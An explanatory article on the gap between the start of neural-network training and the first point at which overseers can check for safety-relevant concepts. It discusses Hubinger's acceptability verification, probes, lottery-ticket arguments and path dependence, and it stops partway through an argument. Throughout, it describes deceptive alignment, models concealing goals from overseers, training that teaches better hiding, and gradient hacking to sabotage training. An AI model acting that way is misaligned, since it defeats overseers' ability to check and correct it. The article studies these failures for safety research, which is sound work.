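# The oversight gap before a model acquires concepts an overseer can check

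## What is the oversight gap?

The oversight gap is the part of a neural network's training before anyone can check the network for a given safety-relevant property. A network starts as random numbers and gains its abilities over weeks or months. At first, nothing in it corresponds to a long-term plan or to the knowledge that people are testing it. An overseer (the people, software tools or other models that judge the network) who searches for such things at that stage will find nothing, whether the network will later turn out well or badly. This is a problem for proposals in which an overseer approves a network at regular points in training and each approval relies on the one before, because the first approval has no earlier one to rely on.

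### Training and checkpoints

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large language model has billions of weights. An algorithm sets them, rather than a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes, so that the model's performance improves.

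For a language model the first and longest exercise is predicting text. The network reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. A formula known as the loss then scores the prediction by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. Suppose the passage is "salt and" and the network gives "pepper" a probability of 2%. The loss is −ln(0.02), about 3.9. At 60% it would be about 0.5. The algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

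new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the list of those sensitivities, one per weight, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the shift. One such update, usually averaged over a large batch of text, is a training step. Each step improves the current weights without using any plan for the finished network, so early learning can affect later learning.

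Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict general text. Midtraining is a shorter final stretch of this training on selected data. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or an agent, using worked examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of open language models with checkpoints at step 0, before any learning, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine more training runs for each of five model sizes and reports 154 checkpoints per run, the last at step 143,000. Researchers can study the network at any checkpoint, but they can only infer what happens between checkpoints. For example, a change at step 1,300 first shows up in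 the checkpoint from step 2,000.

### What it means to represent a concept

When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activations. The weights of a checkpoint stay fixed while the activations vary with the input, and researchers usually look for concepts in the activations.

Researchers do not agree on when a network "represents" something. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word and found four recurring ideas: an internal state carries information about the world, that information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a format the rest of the system can use, and the system actually uses it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object,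 but the brain has to process them further before the object's identity is easy to read off.

For oversight, it makes sense to define a concept as any information about the world or its own situation that a model represents internally and can use. Correlation is too weak a standard, since almost any activation correlates with something in the input. Proof that the model acts on the information is stronger evidence, but an overseer would also want to know about concepts the model could use and hasn't used yet.

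### Reading the inside and testing the outside

An overseer can check a checkpoint by reading its activations or by looking at its outputs.

The simplest reading tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to test whether language models choose a rhyme before they write the line that contains it. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", let them write the second, and recorded the activations at the line break. They then used a probe to predict the rhyming word from those activations, on average about eight tokens before the word appeared. In the largest model of each of three families, this probe predicted the word much better than similar probes applied further into the second line.

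Ma and Rui also tested whether the models used the information the probe had found. They replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, this switched the ending to the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and made almost no use of the information at the line break, even though the probe could read it. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but researchers have to intervene on the activations to show that the network depends on it.

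A probe finds only the concept its maker had in mind. Feature dictionaries start from the other end. A sparse autoencoder, the commonest kind, learns a large stock of directions in activation space, known as features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength on the current input, with most of the strengths at zero. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and label the feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, labelled one feature in a Pythia model as a detector of plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". They used a crosscoder, a dictionary shared by several checkpoints, which lets researchers follow one feature through training without matching up separate dictionaries. It is still unclear how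 far to trust such dictionaries. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and concluded that differences in design, evaluation and experimental setting make it hard to judge how well sparse autoencoders work.

A behavioural test examines only what a network outputs for given inputs, not its activations. BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) discusses a pair made up of the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. These tests take little compute, and they can be run on any checkpoint because even an untrained network outputs probabilities. They show what a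 network does on the inputs that someone thought to try, but not why it does it.

Many proponents of internal checks worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it understands the training process and wants to keep its own, different goals. Training would alter a model that acted on such goals openly, so the model protects them by behaving well until training can no longer change it. "Wants" need not imply feelings, only that the network selects its outputs for their effect on whether its goal survives. The definition requires a model to have some notion of training, of how its outputs affect its own weights, and of a later time when it can act differently, so ordinary lying or cheating does not meet it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, which is one ingredient of deceptive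 alignment but does not by itself make a model deceptive. Because a deceptively aligned model would deliberately pass behavioural tests, some researchers would rather check for an ingredient that deception requires, and do so before a model becomes deceptive.

### The checkable time and the shaping time

Two working definitions make the gap more exact. Neither is an established term.

The checkable time is the first checkpoint at which a validated tool can determine whether the property is present. "Validated" means that someone has shown the tool to work on that checkpoint, for instance by training the property into a copy and confirming that the tool detects it in the copy but not in the original. Good results on the finished model are not enough to validate the tool for an earlier checkpoint.

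The shaping time is when training begins to influence the network's later goal in a way that is hard to undo. The network need not have a goal at that point, as long as something in its weights affects which goals or dispositions it later acquires. The difficulty of undoing this influence ranges from a bias that a few hundred more training steps would erase, which hardly counts, to one that forces the developer to restart the run, which clearly does.

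The gap runs from the start of training to the checkable time, and it matters only if the shaping time falls inside it. In a hypothetical run of 143,000 steps, a tool might first work at step 20,000. If shaping begins at step 60,000, the overseer has already had a working tool for 40,000 steps, so the gap does no harm. But if shaping begins at step 3,000, training pushes the network towards some goal for 17,000 steps before anyone can check which one.

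Better tools can make the checkable time earlier, but not earlier than the point when the model has something to read. They don't change the shaping time, which depends on the data, the network and the order of training. The shaping time is also much harder to find, because a researcher has to train several copies of the model differently at the start, train them the same way afterwards, and see whether the difference lasts.

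*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* gives a small example from grammar. It argues that a model early in training predicts roughly from pairs of adjacent words. In a large corpus of American English, the relevant counts favour "about" over "irritating" by 649 to 1, which pushes the model towards the ungrammatical sentence about Patrick. The paper hypothesises that a strong enough push at this stage leaves the model stuck with the error. If so, the shaping time for this point of grammar comes very early. This is still a hypothesis about one older model family, OPT, and a grammatical error is very different from a goal.

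### Asking a beginner how far ahead it plans

Suppose an overseer believes that a model that plans only a few words ahead cannot be deceptively aligned, and so decides to measure planning distance at every checkpoint. The overseer could use the definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), under which a model plans if it represents a later word internally before reaching it and this representation influences the words in between. The paper's motivating example is an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began, and when the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead.

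Now apply the question to a very early checkpoint. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints from models of 14 million to 12 billion weights, in three different architectures. In all of them the predictions first came to resemble the plain frequencies of words, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, had seen the start of this progression in an older generation of models, and the later study shows that it holds well beyond them. A network that has learned only word frequencies gives each word the same probability whatever came before:

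probability of a word ≈ its count in the training text ÷ all words in the training text

The model ranks "the" near the top after "salt and", where an English speaker wouldn't expect it. It doesn't use the earlier words in the text, let alone predictions of later ones.

A tool that reports a planning distance of zero for this frequency-only network is correct, but the overseer learns nothing from the result because every network gets it at this stage, including one that will later plan months ahead. A careless tool could even report planning where there is none. If the network always writes its most probable word, it will repeat that word forever, and a probe can then predict the word fifty places ahead without error. Ma and Rui guarded against this kind of mistake by comparing their probes with a baseline that used only token frequency. In ordinary text, even in large, fully trained models,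 the probes did no better than the baseline at a distance of eight tokens. Without the comparison, some of the probes' accuracy on common words might have been mistaken for evidence of planning.

### Absent, unreadable or concealed

One reason a check can find nothing is that the model is concealing the concept. Concealment is a separate problem from the oversight gap. It requires the model to have the concept and some understanding of how people look for it.

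The concept may instead be absent, as planning is in the frequency-only network. Better tools will not help in that case, because there is nothing to find. The overseer can either wait or look for a simpler property that the network already has and that is relevant to what it will become.

The remaining possibility is that the concept is present in a form that the tool cannot read, like the identity of an object in the signals from the retina. A better tool would help here, and the obvious candidate is a more flexible probe. But Ma and Rui point out that such a probe can score well by memorising the labels in its training set, in which case its success would be weak evidence about the network.

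A concept that a model lacks looks the same to an overseer as one it holds in an unreadable form. Ma and Rui found no reliable sign of a special rhyme signal at the line break in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. We cannot tell from the probe's score whether those models form no such signal there or hold it in a form that a linear probe misses. The difference is important for oversight because a model may already be acting on a concept it holds in an unreadable form, which it could not do if it lacked the concept.

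## What does checking every checkpoint assume about the first one?

A chain of checks works like a proof by induction. To prove a claim about every whole number, a mathematician proves it for the lowest number, the base case, and then shows that if the claim holds for any number, it also holds for the next. In training, each checkpoint corresponds to a number, and the first checkpoint is the base case.

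Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, developed a detailed scheme of this kind around 2020 and called it acceptability verification. The write-up came out in 2022, after he had stopped the project and his views on alignment had changed. The write-up is still useful because it states what must be true at the start of training, and at every later step, for the checks to guarantee anything.

In this scheme the developer starts with a simple model that is not deceptive and makes it more capable, while an overseer with tools for reading its internals judges whether it is acceptable. That judgement becomes part of the loss:

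total loss = ordinary loss − overseer's probability that the model is acceptable

Training can lower the total by improving the model's performance or by raising the overseer's confidence in it. Hubinger relied on the ordinary loss for good results on average. The overseer's term is meant only to keep training away from models that would do something terrible, even if only in rare situations.

### Three properties and five regions

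Hubinger sorts all possible models by three yes/no properties. A model is catastrophic if it has the problem that the developer most wants to avoid, such as deceptive alignment. Not being catastrophic is a low bar, since a model that produces gibberish meets it. A model is acceptable if it has the property that the overseer is trying to check, called the acceptability predicate. A model is judged acceptable if the overseer concludes that it satisfies the predicate, whether or not it does.

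Three yes/no properties give eight combinations, and Hubinger sets two conditions that remove three of them. The basic acceptability condition is that no acceptable model is catastrophic. This depends only on the choice of predicate, so a predicate could meet the condition even if nobody had the tools to check whether a model satisfies that predicate. The basic oversight condition is that any non-catastrophic model the overseer judges acceptable really is acceptable.

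| Catastrophic? | Acceptable? | Judged acceptable? | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Effective |
| No | Yes | No | Overseer-disallowed |
| No | No | No | Acceptability-disallowed |
| Yes | No | No | Detectable catastrophic |
| Yes | No | Yes | Undetectable catastrophic |
| No | No | Yes | None: breaks the basic oversight condition |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None: breaks the basic acceptability condition |
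| Yes | Yes | No | None: breaks the basic acceptability condition |

The developer wants the finished model to be in the effective region. The overseer-disallowed region contains acceptable models that the overseer fails to recognise as acceptable, and the acceptability-disallowed region contains harmless models that lack the property and that the overseer correctly rejects. These two regions make up the buffer zone. The two catastrophic regions make up the danger zone.

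The basic oversight condition doesn't cover catastrophic models. Hubinger left them out because a clever enough deceptive model might fool any overseer, and he didn't want the scheme to depend on one that couldn't be fooled. The scheme therefore has to keep training from ever reaching a catastrophic model, even one the overseer could still recognize. If a model is deceptive but bad at hiding it, training may raise the overseer's confidence fastest by making the model better at hiding. To the developer, this would look as if the overseer had found a fault and training had fixed it.

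### Staying out of the danger zone

Hubinger adds three conditions on the path that training takes.

The safe initialization condition is that training does not start in the danger zone. The other conditions are useless without it, because they describe how to avoid entering the danger zone, not how to leave it.

The buffer condition is that no single training step can take a model from the effective region into the danger zone. Without it, the overseer could approve a model, one update could make the model deceptive and good at hiding it, and the overseer could approve it again. In practice an overseer would check only periodically, so the buffer has to be wider than the distance training covers between checks. The later Pythia checkpoints, for example, are a thousand steps apart. Hubinger thought this buffer might be hard to arrange because a small change in the weights can produce a large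 change in what the network does, and because very large models seem to need relatively few steps to learn.

He also warned that a buffer seen early in training might not last. A weak model that starts to deceive will do it clumsily, and the overseer will catch it each time. A more capable model could hide its deception as soon as it began, so the overseer's early success would be misleading.

The oversight gradient condition requires each training step inside the buffer zone to move the model away from the danger zone. Without it, training could carry a model into the danger zone even after the overseer notices in time that the model has stopped being acceptable. Hubinger thought the condition was probably too strong to demand of every step, because each step uses a random batch of data, but hoped that training could come very close to meeting it.

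These conditions form an induction. Suppose a checkpoint is outside the danger zone. If it is in the effective region, the buffer condition keeps the next step out of the danger zone. If it is in the buffer zone, the oversight gradient condition does the same. Either way, the next checkpoint is also outside the danger zone, and the argument repeats until training ends. The base case is the safe initialization condition, which requires only that the first checkpoint be harmless, not that it be acceptable.

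However, a wide buffer rules out many models that are harmless and perhaps very capable. If the best remaining model is much worse than its competitors, developers will have a reason to skip the checks. Hubinger therefore also required that the effective region contain a model nearly as good as the best non-catastrophic one, and that checking not make training much harder.

### Checking for a precursor

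Hubinger's scheme is a form of precursor checking, in which the overseer looks for something that deception needs rather than for deception itself. He gave several reasons for preferring it. A check for deception shows only that the model isn't deceptive yet. Once a model is deceptive, it works against the overseer, and a tool that caught earlier attempts may miss more competent ones. Penalising deception can also teach concealment, as described above.

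He also cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave deceptively. This seems the weakest of his reasons. An overseer only needs a method that works on the networks that training produces, and the theorem also applies to many of the precursors that an overseer might check through behaviour.

His leading candidate for the predicate was "demonstrably myopic". A myopic model, roughly speaking, chooses its present output without regard to what it could gain later. A deceptively aligned model behaves well now in order to gain something later, so a model has no reason to deceive if no part of its decision depends on later gains.

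Hubinger considered a more concrete account based on HCH, an arrangement in which an idealised person can put questions to copies of themselves, each of whom can question further copies. Under this account, a model is myopic if it returns whatever its own model of HCH would return for the same input. It could still produce a careful plan for the next ten years if that is what the idealised person would have written, but it would not be pursuing the plan's success as a goal of its own.

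Checking for a precursor is useful only if the bad outcome can't happen without it. If a model can become deceptive by another route, the check will miss it. Hubinger gave an example against simply limiting how far ahead a model plans. A myopic model, which looks only a short way ahead, might still cooperate with later versions of itself, and the result could resemble a single model pursuing a long-term goal. Other critics doubted that myopia was the right target, and one suggested checking instead that a model penalises itself for gaining power, which might reduce performance less.

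Requiring a model to be "demonstrably" myopic also sets a high standard for the tools. The overseer has to establish that no long-term goal is active anywhere in the network, which is much harder than explaining one component well. In an earlier post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger described how a model might be harmless now but become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. To approve a model, the overseer has to rule out that change as well.

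### Is a random network safe?

Hubinger thought it pretty likely that the safe initialization condition holds for a network with random weights, at least where deception is the main worry. A deceptive model needs some understanding of the training process it is in, and he found it improbable that random weights would contain that understanding. This is a strong argument against the model being deceptive at step 0. But the starting weights could still favour one later outcome over another, and Hubinger allowed that the basic structure of a future deceptive model might already be present in them.

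He named two exceptions. In the first, the developer starts with a model that already predicts text, rather than with random weights, and tries to make it safe through further training. His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about people, computers and possibly AI training before the first check, so the argument from ignorance no longer applies. This exception is now the normal case for developers who begin their safety work in post-training. Their first checkpoint is the last checkpoint of a long earlier process, and they have to judge it on evidence.

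His other exception comes from research on "lottery tickets". *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* recounts that Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018 that a large random network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in no more steps. To find such a subnetwork, researchers typically train the whole network, delete the connections whose weights ended up small, return the remaining weights to their original random values and train again. Those original values matter, so the subnetwork's success depends partly on chance.

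A winning ticket in this original sense still has to learn the task. In the multi-prize version of the hypothesis, as Hubinger described it, the finished network might essentially be present at the start as a subnetwork, and training would only have to bring it out. If so, a run that produced a deceptive network would have begun with a deceptive subnetwork. Hubinger thought this unlikely, again because the subnetwork would need to understand training before any training had happened.

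Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, took the possibility more seriously. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* he argued that some versions of the hypothesis seem to imply that random networks already contain deceptive agents. A commentary on his post, *parsing abram on gradations of inner alignment obstacles*, explains that a method that works by never introducing deception, as a chain of checks does, will fail if deception is there from the start. In the discussion below it, one participant described the most worrying version, the "tangent space hypothesis", in which training discards every subnetwork that scores less than perfectly and picks one of the rest more or less at random. A deceptive subnetwork that scores perfectly then has the same chance as an honest one, and if there are more deceptive ones, the result will probably be deceptive.

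The obvious reply is that "contains" is too easy a standard. The same discussion includes the point that a rock also contains deceptive agents, if we interpret its physical states as a large enough mixture of computations. Counting subnetworks leads to the same conclusion. Each connection can be kept or deleted, so a network with only 1,000 connections has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subnetworks, about 10³⁰¹. For almost anything a network of that size can compute, it wouldn't be surprising if some subnetwork computed it. The question for safety is whether training would single out a harmful one.

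The worry could also be mistaken in two other ways. Deceptive subnetworks might be present but so heavily outnumbered by harmless ones that they don't affect the result. Or a subnetwork might become deceptive only through training. The second possibility fits the original hypothesis, in which a ticket has to learn, and it would satisfy the safe initialization condition. But the overseer would then find nothing deceptive at step 0, even though a subnetwork would later become deceptive.

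Recent work on small networks gives some idea of how much is settled by the initial draw. Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, studied networks with a single hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. The incoming weights of each neuron can be pictured as an arrow, and the training data pull that arrow towards a target direction. At the start of training this target is approximately:

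target direction ≈ sum of the inputs in one class − sum of the inputs in the other class

Only inputs that activate the neuron count towards the sums, so different neurons can have different targets. Pinson's mathematical analysis shows that the arrow grows faster the smaller its angle to its target. Neurons that start out nearly aligned therefore get large early, account for most of the reduction in the loss, and leave little error for the others to learn from. On a task built from a standard collection of small photographs, a neuron's angle to its target before training largely predicted the final size of its weights.

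So the starting weights matter a great deal in these networks, but they give a neuron a head start only on a particular task. The target direction comes from the data, and a neuron that is well placed for one task may be badly placed for another. This looks closer to Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis than to the idea that training selects an already finished network. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, go further and call the lottery picture misleading because it treats subnetworks as isolated from the rest of the network. If they are right, training is not a parallel search through ready-made candidates, and the tangent space version of the worry loses much of its support. Neither work tested anything like a deceptive language model, and the networks that Pinson analysed are far simpler than the transformers behind current language models.

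Hubinger's judgement about random networks looks sound. The evidence for tickets suggests that initial weights can favour some solutions over others, but it gives little reason to expect that a random network already contains a working deceiver.

### A harmless network that fails the check

A random network may be harmless and still cause a problem for the scheme. This part applies Hubinger's conditions to a case he did not work through, a network that has no concepts yet. The example is the frequency-only network from early in pretraining, because it has no concept of a reader, a goal or a later time.

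If the overseer checks whether this network is deceptive, the correct answer is no. We can call this a trivial pass, meaning that every network at this stage of training would get the same result. A substantive pass is one that a network of similar ability could have failed. The difference shows up in how much the overseer should learn from the result, which follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of a good outcome after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if the run will end well ÷ chance of a pass if it will end badly)

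When every network passes, the chance of passing is 1 whether or not the run will end in deception, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If the overseer thought before the check that one run in ten would end in deception, the estimate should still be one in ten afterwards.

A proof by induction can be sound even if its base case is trivial. For example, if n people all shake hands with each other, there are n(n−1)/2 handshakes. This is trivially true for one person, since there are no handshakes, and the rest of the proof shows that each newcomer adds the right number. In the same way, a trivial "not deceptive" at step 0 meets the safe initialization condition. The guarantee then depends entirely on the later steps, which need a predicate that the overseer can check.

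The frequency-only network is harmless, but it is unacceptable if the predicate is "demonstrably myopic". On the HCH account, a myopic model returns what its model of an idealised person would return, and this network has no model of a person.

If the overseer correctly rejects it, the run begins in the acceptability-disallowed region, which is part of the buffer zone. The oversight gradient condition then applies from the first step. But the overseer can only influence training through changes in its verdict. Written out for a single step, the update is:

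new weights = old weights − learning rate × (gradient of the ordinary loss − gradient of the overseer's probability)

Suppose the overseer's tool finds nothing to read and reports a 5% chance of acceptability for this network and every network close to it. Because that probability doesn't change with the weights, its gradient is zero, and the next training step depends only on the ordinary loss. The model may well end up somewhere harmless, but the overseer's condition, which was supposed to guarantee that, has done nothing to bring it about.

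It could be worse if the verdict does vary, but for an irrelevant reason. For instance, a badly designed planning probe might respond to how often the network repeats its most common word. Training would then change how often the network repeats that word, and the overseer would become more confident even though nothing related to myopia had changed. Hubinger expected this kind of problem, in which training fits the checking signal but misses the property behind it, to be solvable as long as the model was not yet deceptive. That seems reasonable when there is a property to measure, but in this case there isn't one.

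The overseer might instead pass the network, perhaps because it is so obviously harmless. The network would then be judged acceptable despite being neither acceptable nor catastrophic. The basic oversight condition excludes this combination, so the condition would fail at the first checkpoint, and the overseer's later approvals would be in doubt too.

The scheme could instead use a looser definition, under which a model is myopic if it pursues no long-term goal. The frequency-only network meets that definition, and the overseer can demonstrate this by showing that the network ignores everything except word counts. The run then starts in the effective region. But the demonstration works only while the network is unable to plan. Once it can plan, the overseer needs a tool that can tell whether a capable model has a long-term goal. The early passes are no evidence that such a tool exists or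 will be ready in time.

Another, more practical defence is that Hubinger's conditions are sufficient for safety, but a run can break them and still turn out well. If a network needs tens of thousands of steps to learn enough to deceive anyone, training it on the ordinary loss without oversight for the first few thousand may do no harm. This holds as long as deception is the only concern and those early steps do not already influence which goals the model will acquire.

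### Overseers built from the model

The overseer discussed so far is outside the network, but some proposals build the overseer from the model itself, so that its understanding grows with the model's abilities. This might seem to solve the problem of matching the tool to the checkpoint.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sets out one such design, which develops a proposal by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and training penalises the model for them. Some inputs are impossible to produce in advance. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose factors nobody had published when Hubinger wrote the post. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw those factors, which no adversary could show it in training. In the relaxed version the adversary only has to describe a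 situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer estimates the risk:

estimated risk ≈ chance that such a situation arises in use × chance that the model then behaves unacceptably

The overseer here is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can ask the model questions. The overseer should therefore know about any trigger the model knows about.

Hubinger saw that this creates a recursion problem, because an overseer built from an unacceptable model may be unacceptable too. He suggested keeping people closely involved, at least at the beginning, and using an older, trusted version of the model as the overseer. If something went wrong, that version could run a binary search over the intervening steps to find where the fault appeared, then restart training just before it. Searching a thousand steps this way takes about ten checks. But both the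 search and the older overseer depend on an earlier version that deserves trust, and the first checkpoint has no earlier version.

People or a finished model from a previous generation could fill the role at that point. Either would know far more than the new network, but they would still face the problem of the flat verdict because the network would have no concepts for them to read. Hubinger wanted the overseer to be uncertain by default and to approve a model only if it was transparent enough for any fault to show. This is a sensible precaution against bad models, but he acknowledged that uncertainty is not enough to certify a good one. Such an overseer would stay uncertain about a network that has no concepts.

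Christiano later made a more ambitious proposal: to train a question-answerer alongside the model that could report everything the model knows. His main example was gradient hacking, in which a model that understands its own training behaves badly at certain settings of its weights to steer training away from them. This would succeed under a fixed loss, so Christiano would instead ask the question-answerer what the loss should be for the current weights. Any knowledge the model used to sabotage training would also be available to the question-answerer, which could use it to expose the sabotage and correct for it. He was not sure this would work, and expected the eventual method to look quite different.

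This idea is appealing because the defence becomes available at the same time as the threat. Early in training, neither is present. A question-answerer that knows only word frequencies could add nothing to the standard formula if asked what the loss should be. Christiano could fairly reply that nothing more is needed, because such a model cannot sabotage anything.

That answer covers harm that a model plans, but the oversight gap also includes changes that nobody planned. If an early training step makes a certain goal more likely to develop later, that information isn't in the network, so a question-answerer limited to the network's information cannot report it. At that stage, an overseer can instead examine the data and the training procedure. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* recommends giving the overseer access to a model's training history for a different reason, to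 check that nobody built the model to deceive. For a network with no concepts, that history would be the overseer's most informative evidence.

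## Could a goal be shaped before anyone can check it?

Researchers disagree about whether anything that happens during the oversight gap affects the goals a model ends up with. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a goal and how easily later training can change one.

### Why a dangerous goal needs concepts

The case for ignoring the gap starts from a definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024). To plan towards a goal, a model must represent both the outcomes its behaviour could influence and predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes. It must also consistently use these representations to choose actions that it predicts will lead to certain favoured outcomes, which are its goals. The frequency-only network represents no outcomes, so it cannot have a goal in this sense.

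David Wheaton, who thinks deceptive alignment is very unlikely to arise by default, lists four requirements for it. The model must have a goal about the outside world, care about results beyond the current episode, understand what its developers are training it to do, and have situational awareness. An episode is one self-contained attempt at a task, such as one level of a game, and training scores the model only on what happens within it. Situational awareness is knowledge about its own circumstances that the model can use when it acts, including that it is a model in training.

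From this we can build an argument that the gap is harmless:

1. A deceptively aligned model needs a long-term goal and an understanding of its own training.
2. Both require concepts, such as outcomes, later times and training itself.
3. Once a model has a concept, an overseer can check for it.
4. So no model can become deceptively aligned before an overseer can check for what deception requires.

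Deception almost certainly requires concepts, but it is doubtful that an overseer can check for a concept as soon as the model has it. A model can have a concept that the overseer cannot read, so the oversight gap can continue after the model acquires the concepts.

### The order in which understanding and goals arrive

Wheaton's argument also covers the time after the concepts appear. He puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1% for AI powerful enough to transform society, if developers train it roughly as they trained GPT-4, with pretraining on text followed by human feedback on many tasks. His main reason is the order in which such training produces understanding and goals.

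Suppose a developer wants a model to follow directions within ethical limits. One model's goal is its own slightly mistaken idea of what that means. It has no separate idea of what the developer wants, so it cannot knowingly pretend to share the developer's goal. Its mistakes reduce its reward, and training corrects the idea. Another model has the same mistaken idea of the developer's wishes, but its goal is to make paperclips. If it also has a long-term goal and situational awareness, it can start pretending to share the developer's goal at once. Wheaton argues that pretraining makes the first case far more likely, because the model already has concepts of following directions and of ethics when post-training begins, and training only has to make it act on them.

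This requires that pretraining not also produce long-term goals or situational awareness. Wheaton points out that pretraining scores each predicted token separately, so a model gains nothing by predicting one token badly in order to do better on a later one. He adds that the two properties help with deception only in combination. A toy formula captures the idea:

training benefit of deception = situational awareness × reach of the goal

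If both start at zero, a small increase in either one alone leaves the product at zero, so the gradient favours neither.

The argument could fail if a model gains situational awareness for some other reason, because the formula implies that a longer-term goal would then become useful. Ngo and colleagues suggest several such reasons, including that accurate information about its own abilities helps a model choose between courses of action. They also found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about matters such as its own architecture and training. GPT-4 had already been through post-training, so this result doesn't contradict Wheaton's claim about pretraining. But newer models recognise tests more often, so developers cannot assume that situational awareness will develop late.

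Another objection is that understanding a goal does not make a model adopt it. Ngo and colleagues write that training selects for low loss and for properties such as simplicity, and the goal people want may not be the simplest. Wheaton answers that a model that already has the right concept does not need to build and maintain a separate proxy. That seems plausible for a text assistant, whose pretraining covers instructions and ethics at length. He accepts that it may not hold where pretraining data are scarce, as in robotics.

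Wheaton's argument relies on early training having a lasting and helpful influence, because the model learns what people want before it has goals of its own. A developer who accepts the argument therefore has good reason to check that this understanding came first.

### A goal and a bias towards one

The argument from concepts rules out an early goal, but not an early bias. A bias here is anything in the weights that makes one later goal likelier than another, given the same remaining training. In other words, two checkpoints differ in bias if:

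chance of goal G after further training from A ≠ chance of goal G after the same training from B

Neither checkpoint has to represent the goal G. For example, two networks might be learning a game in which the coins are round and gold. Early on, the first is better at detecting colour and the second is better at detecting shape. The same later training might lead the first to pursue gold things and the second to pursue round things. An overseer who searched the early checkpoints for goals would correctly find none.

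Some biases do not depend on a training run's history. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes networks that learn to separate red shapes of one kind from blue shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the networks sort by colour and ignore shape, although either rule would have fitted the training examples. Such a bias recurs from run to run, so developers can learn about it from models they have already finished training.

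A model may also pass through a stage between bias and goal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who examines deceptive alignment in his report *Scheming AIs*, describes a model that starts with a mix of heuristics and competing impulses. Training it to collect gold coins might produce various leanings towards coins. Later the model might sort through them and settle on getting as many coins as possible over all time. He compares this to people who adopt very long-term goals after reflecting on ethics, but warns against relying on the comparison, because many people do difficult intellectual work without ever reflecting in this way, and those who do reflect often keep short-term aims.

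If models develop like this, their early leanings would influence a goal before the goal existed. The argument from concepts doesn't rule this out. Whether the influence matters depends on how much of it remains after the rest of training.

### How an early proxy could last

Hubinger calls this question path dependence. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what happens during each run. If it is low, they converge on much the same solution regardless of what happened early on.

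The evidence he gave in 2022 on whether the route taken in training matters was mixed, and it came from systems that are now old. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, several times on the same data, and the copies sometimes performed very differently on related tasks. Reinforcement learning showed similar variation, with identical set-ups sometimes learning a task and sometimes learning almost nothing. The evidence that the route matters little included grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic makes little progress for a long time and then settles on the exact method. Mingard and colleagues had also compared ordinary training with a procedure that draws weights at random and keeps only the networks that perform well. The two procedures had fairly similar chances of producing a particular solution, which also suggests that the route matters little.

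Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought the truth could lie between low and high. More recently, Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that goals learnt early can persist and influence later ones, at least in the agents they trained on sequences of tasks.

His argument for deception under high path dependence runs as follows:

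1. Early in training, a model learns proxies, which are things that tend to go along with reward.
2. It comes to understand its training before its proxies match what the developers want.
3. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal then raises its reward, because the model behaves well in order to protect that goal.
4. From then on, any long-term goal earns the same reward, so training no longer pushes the goal in any direction.
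5. The finished model therefore keeps a proxy that it picked up early.

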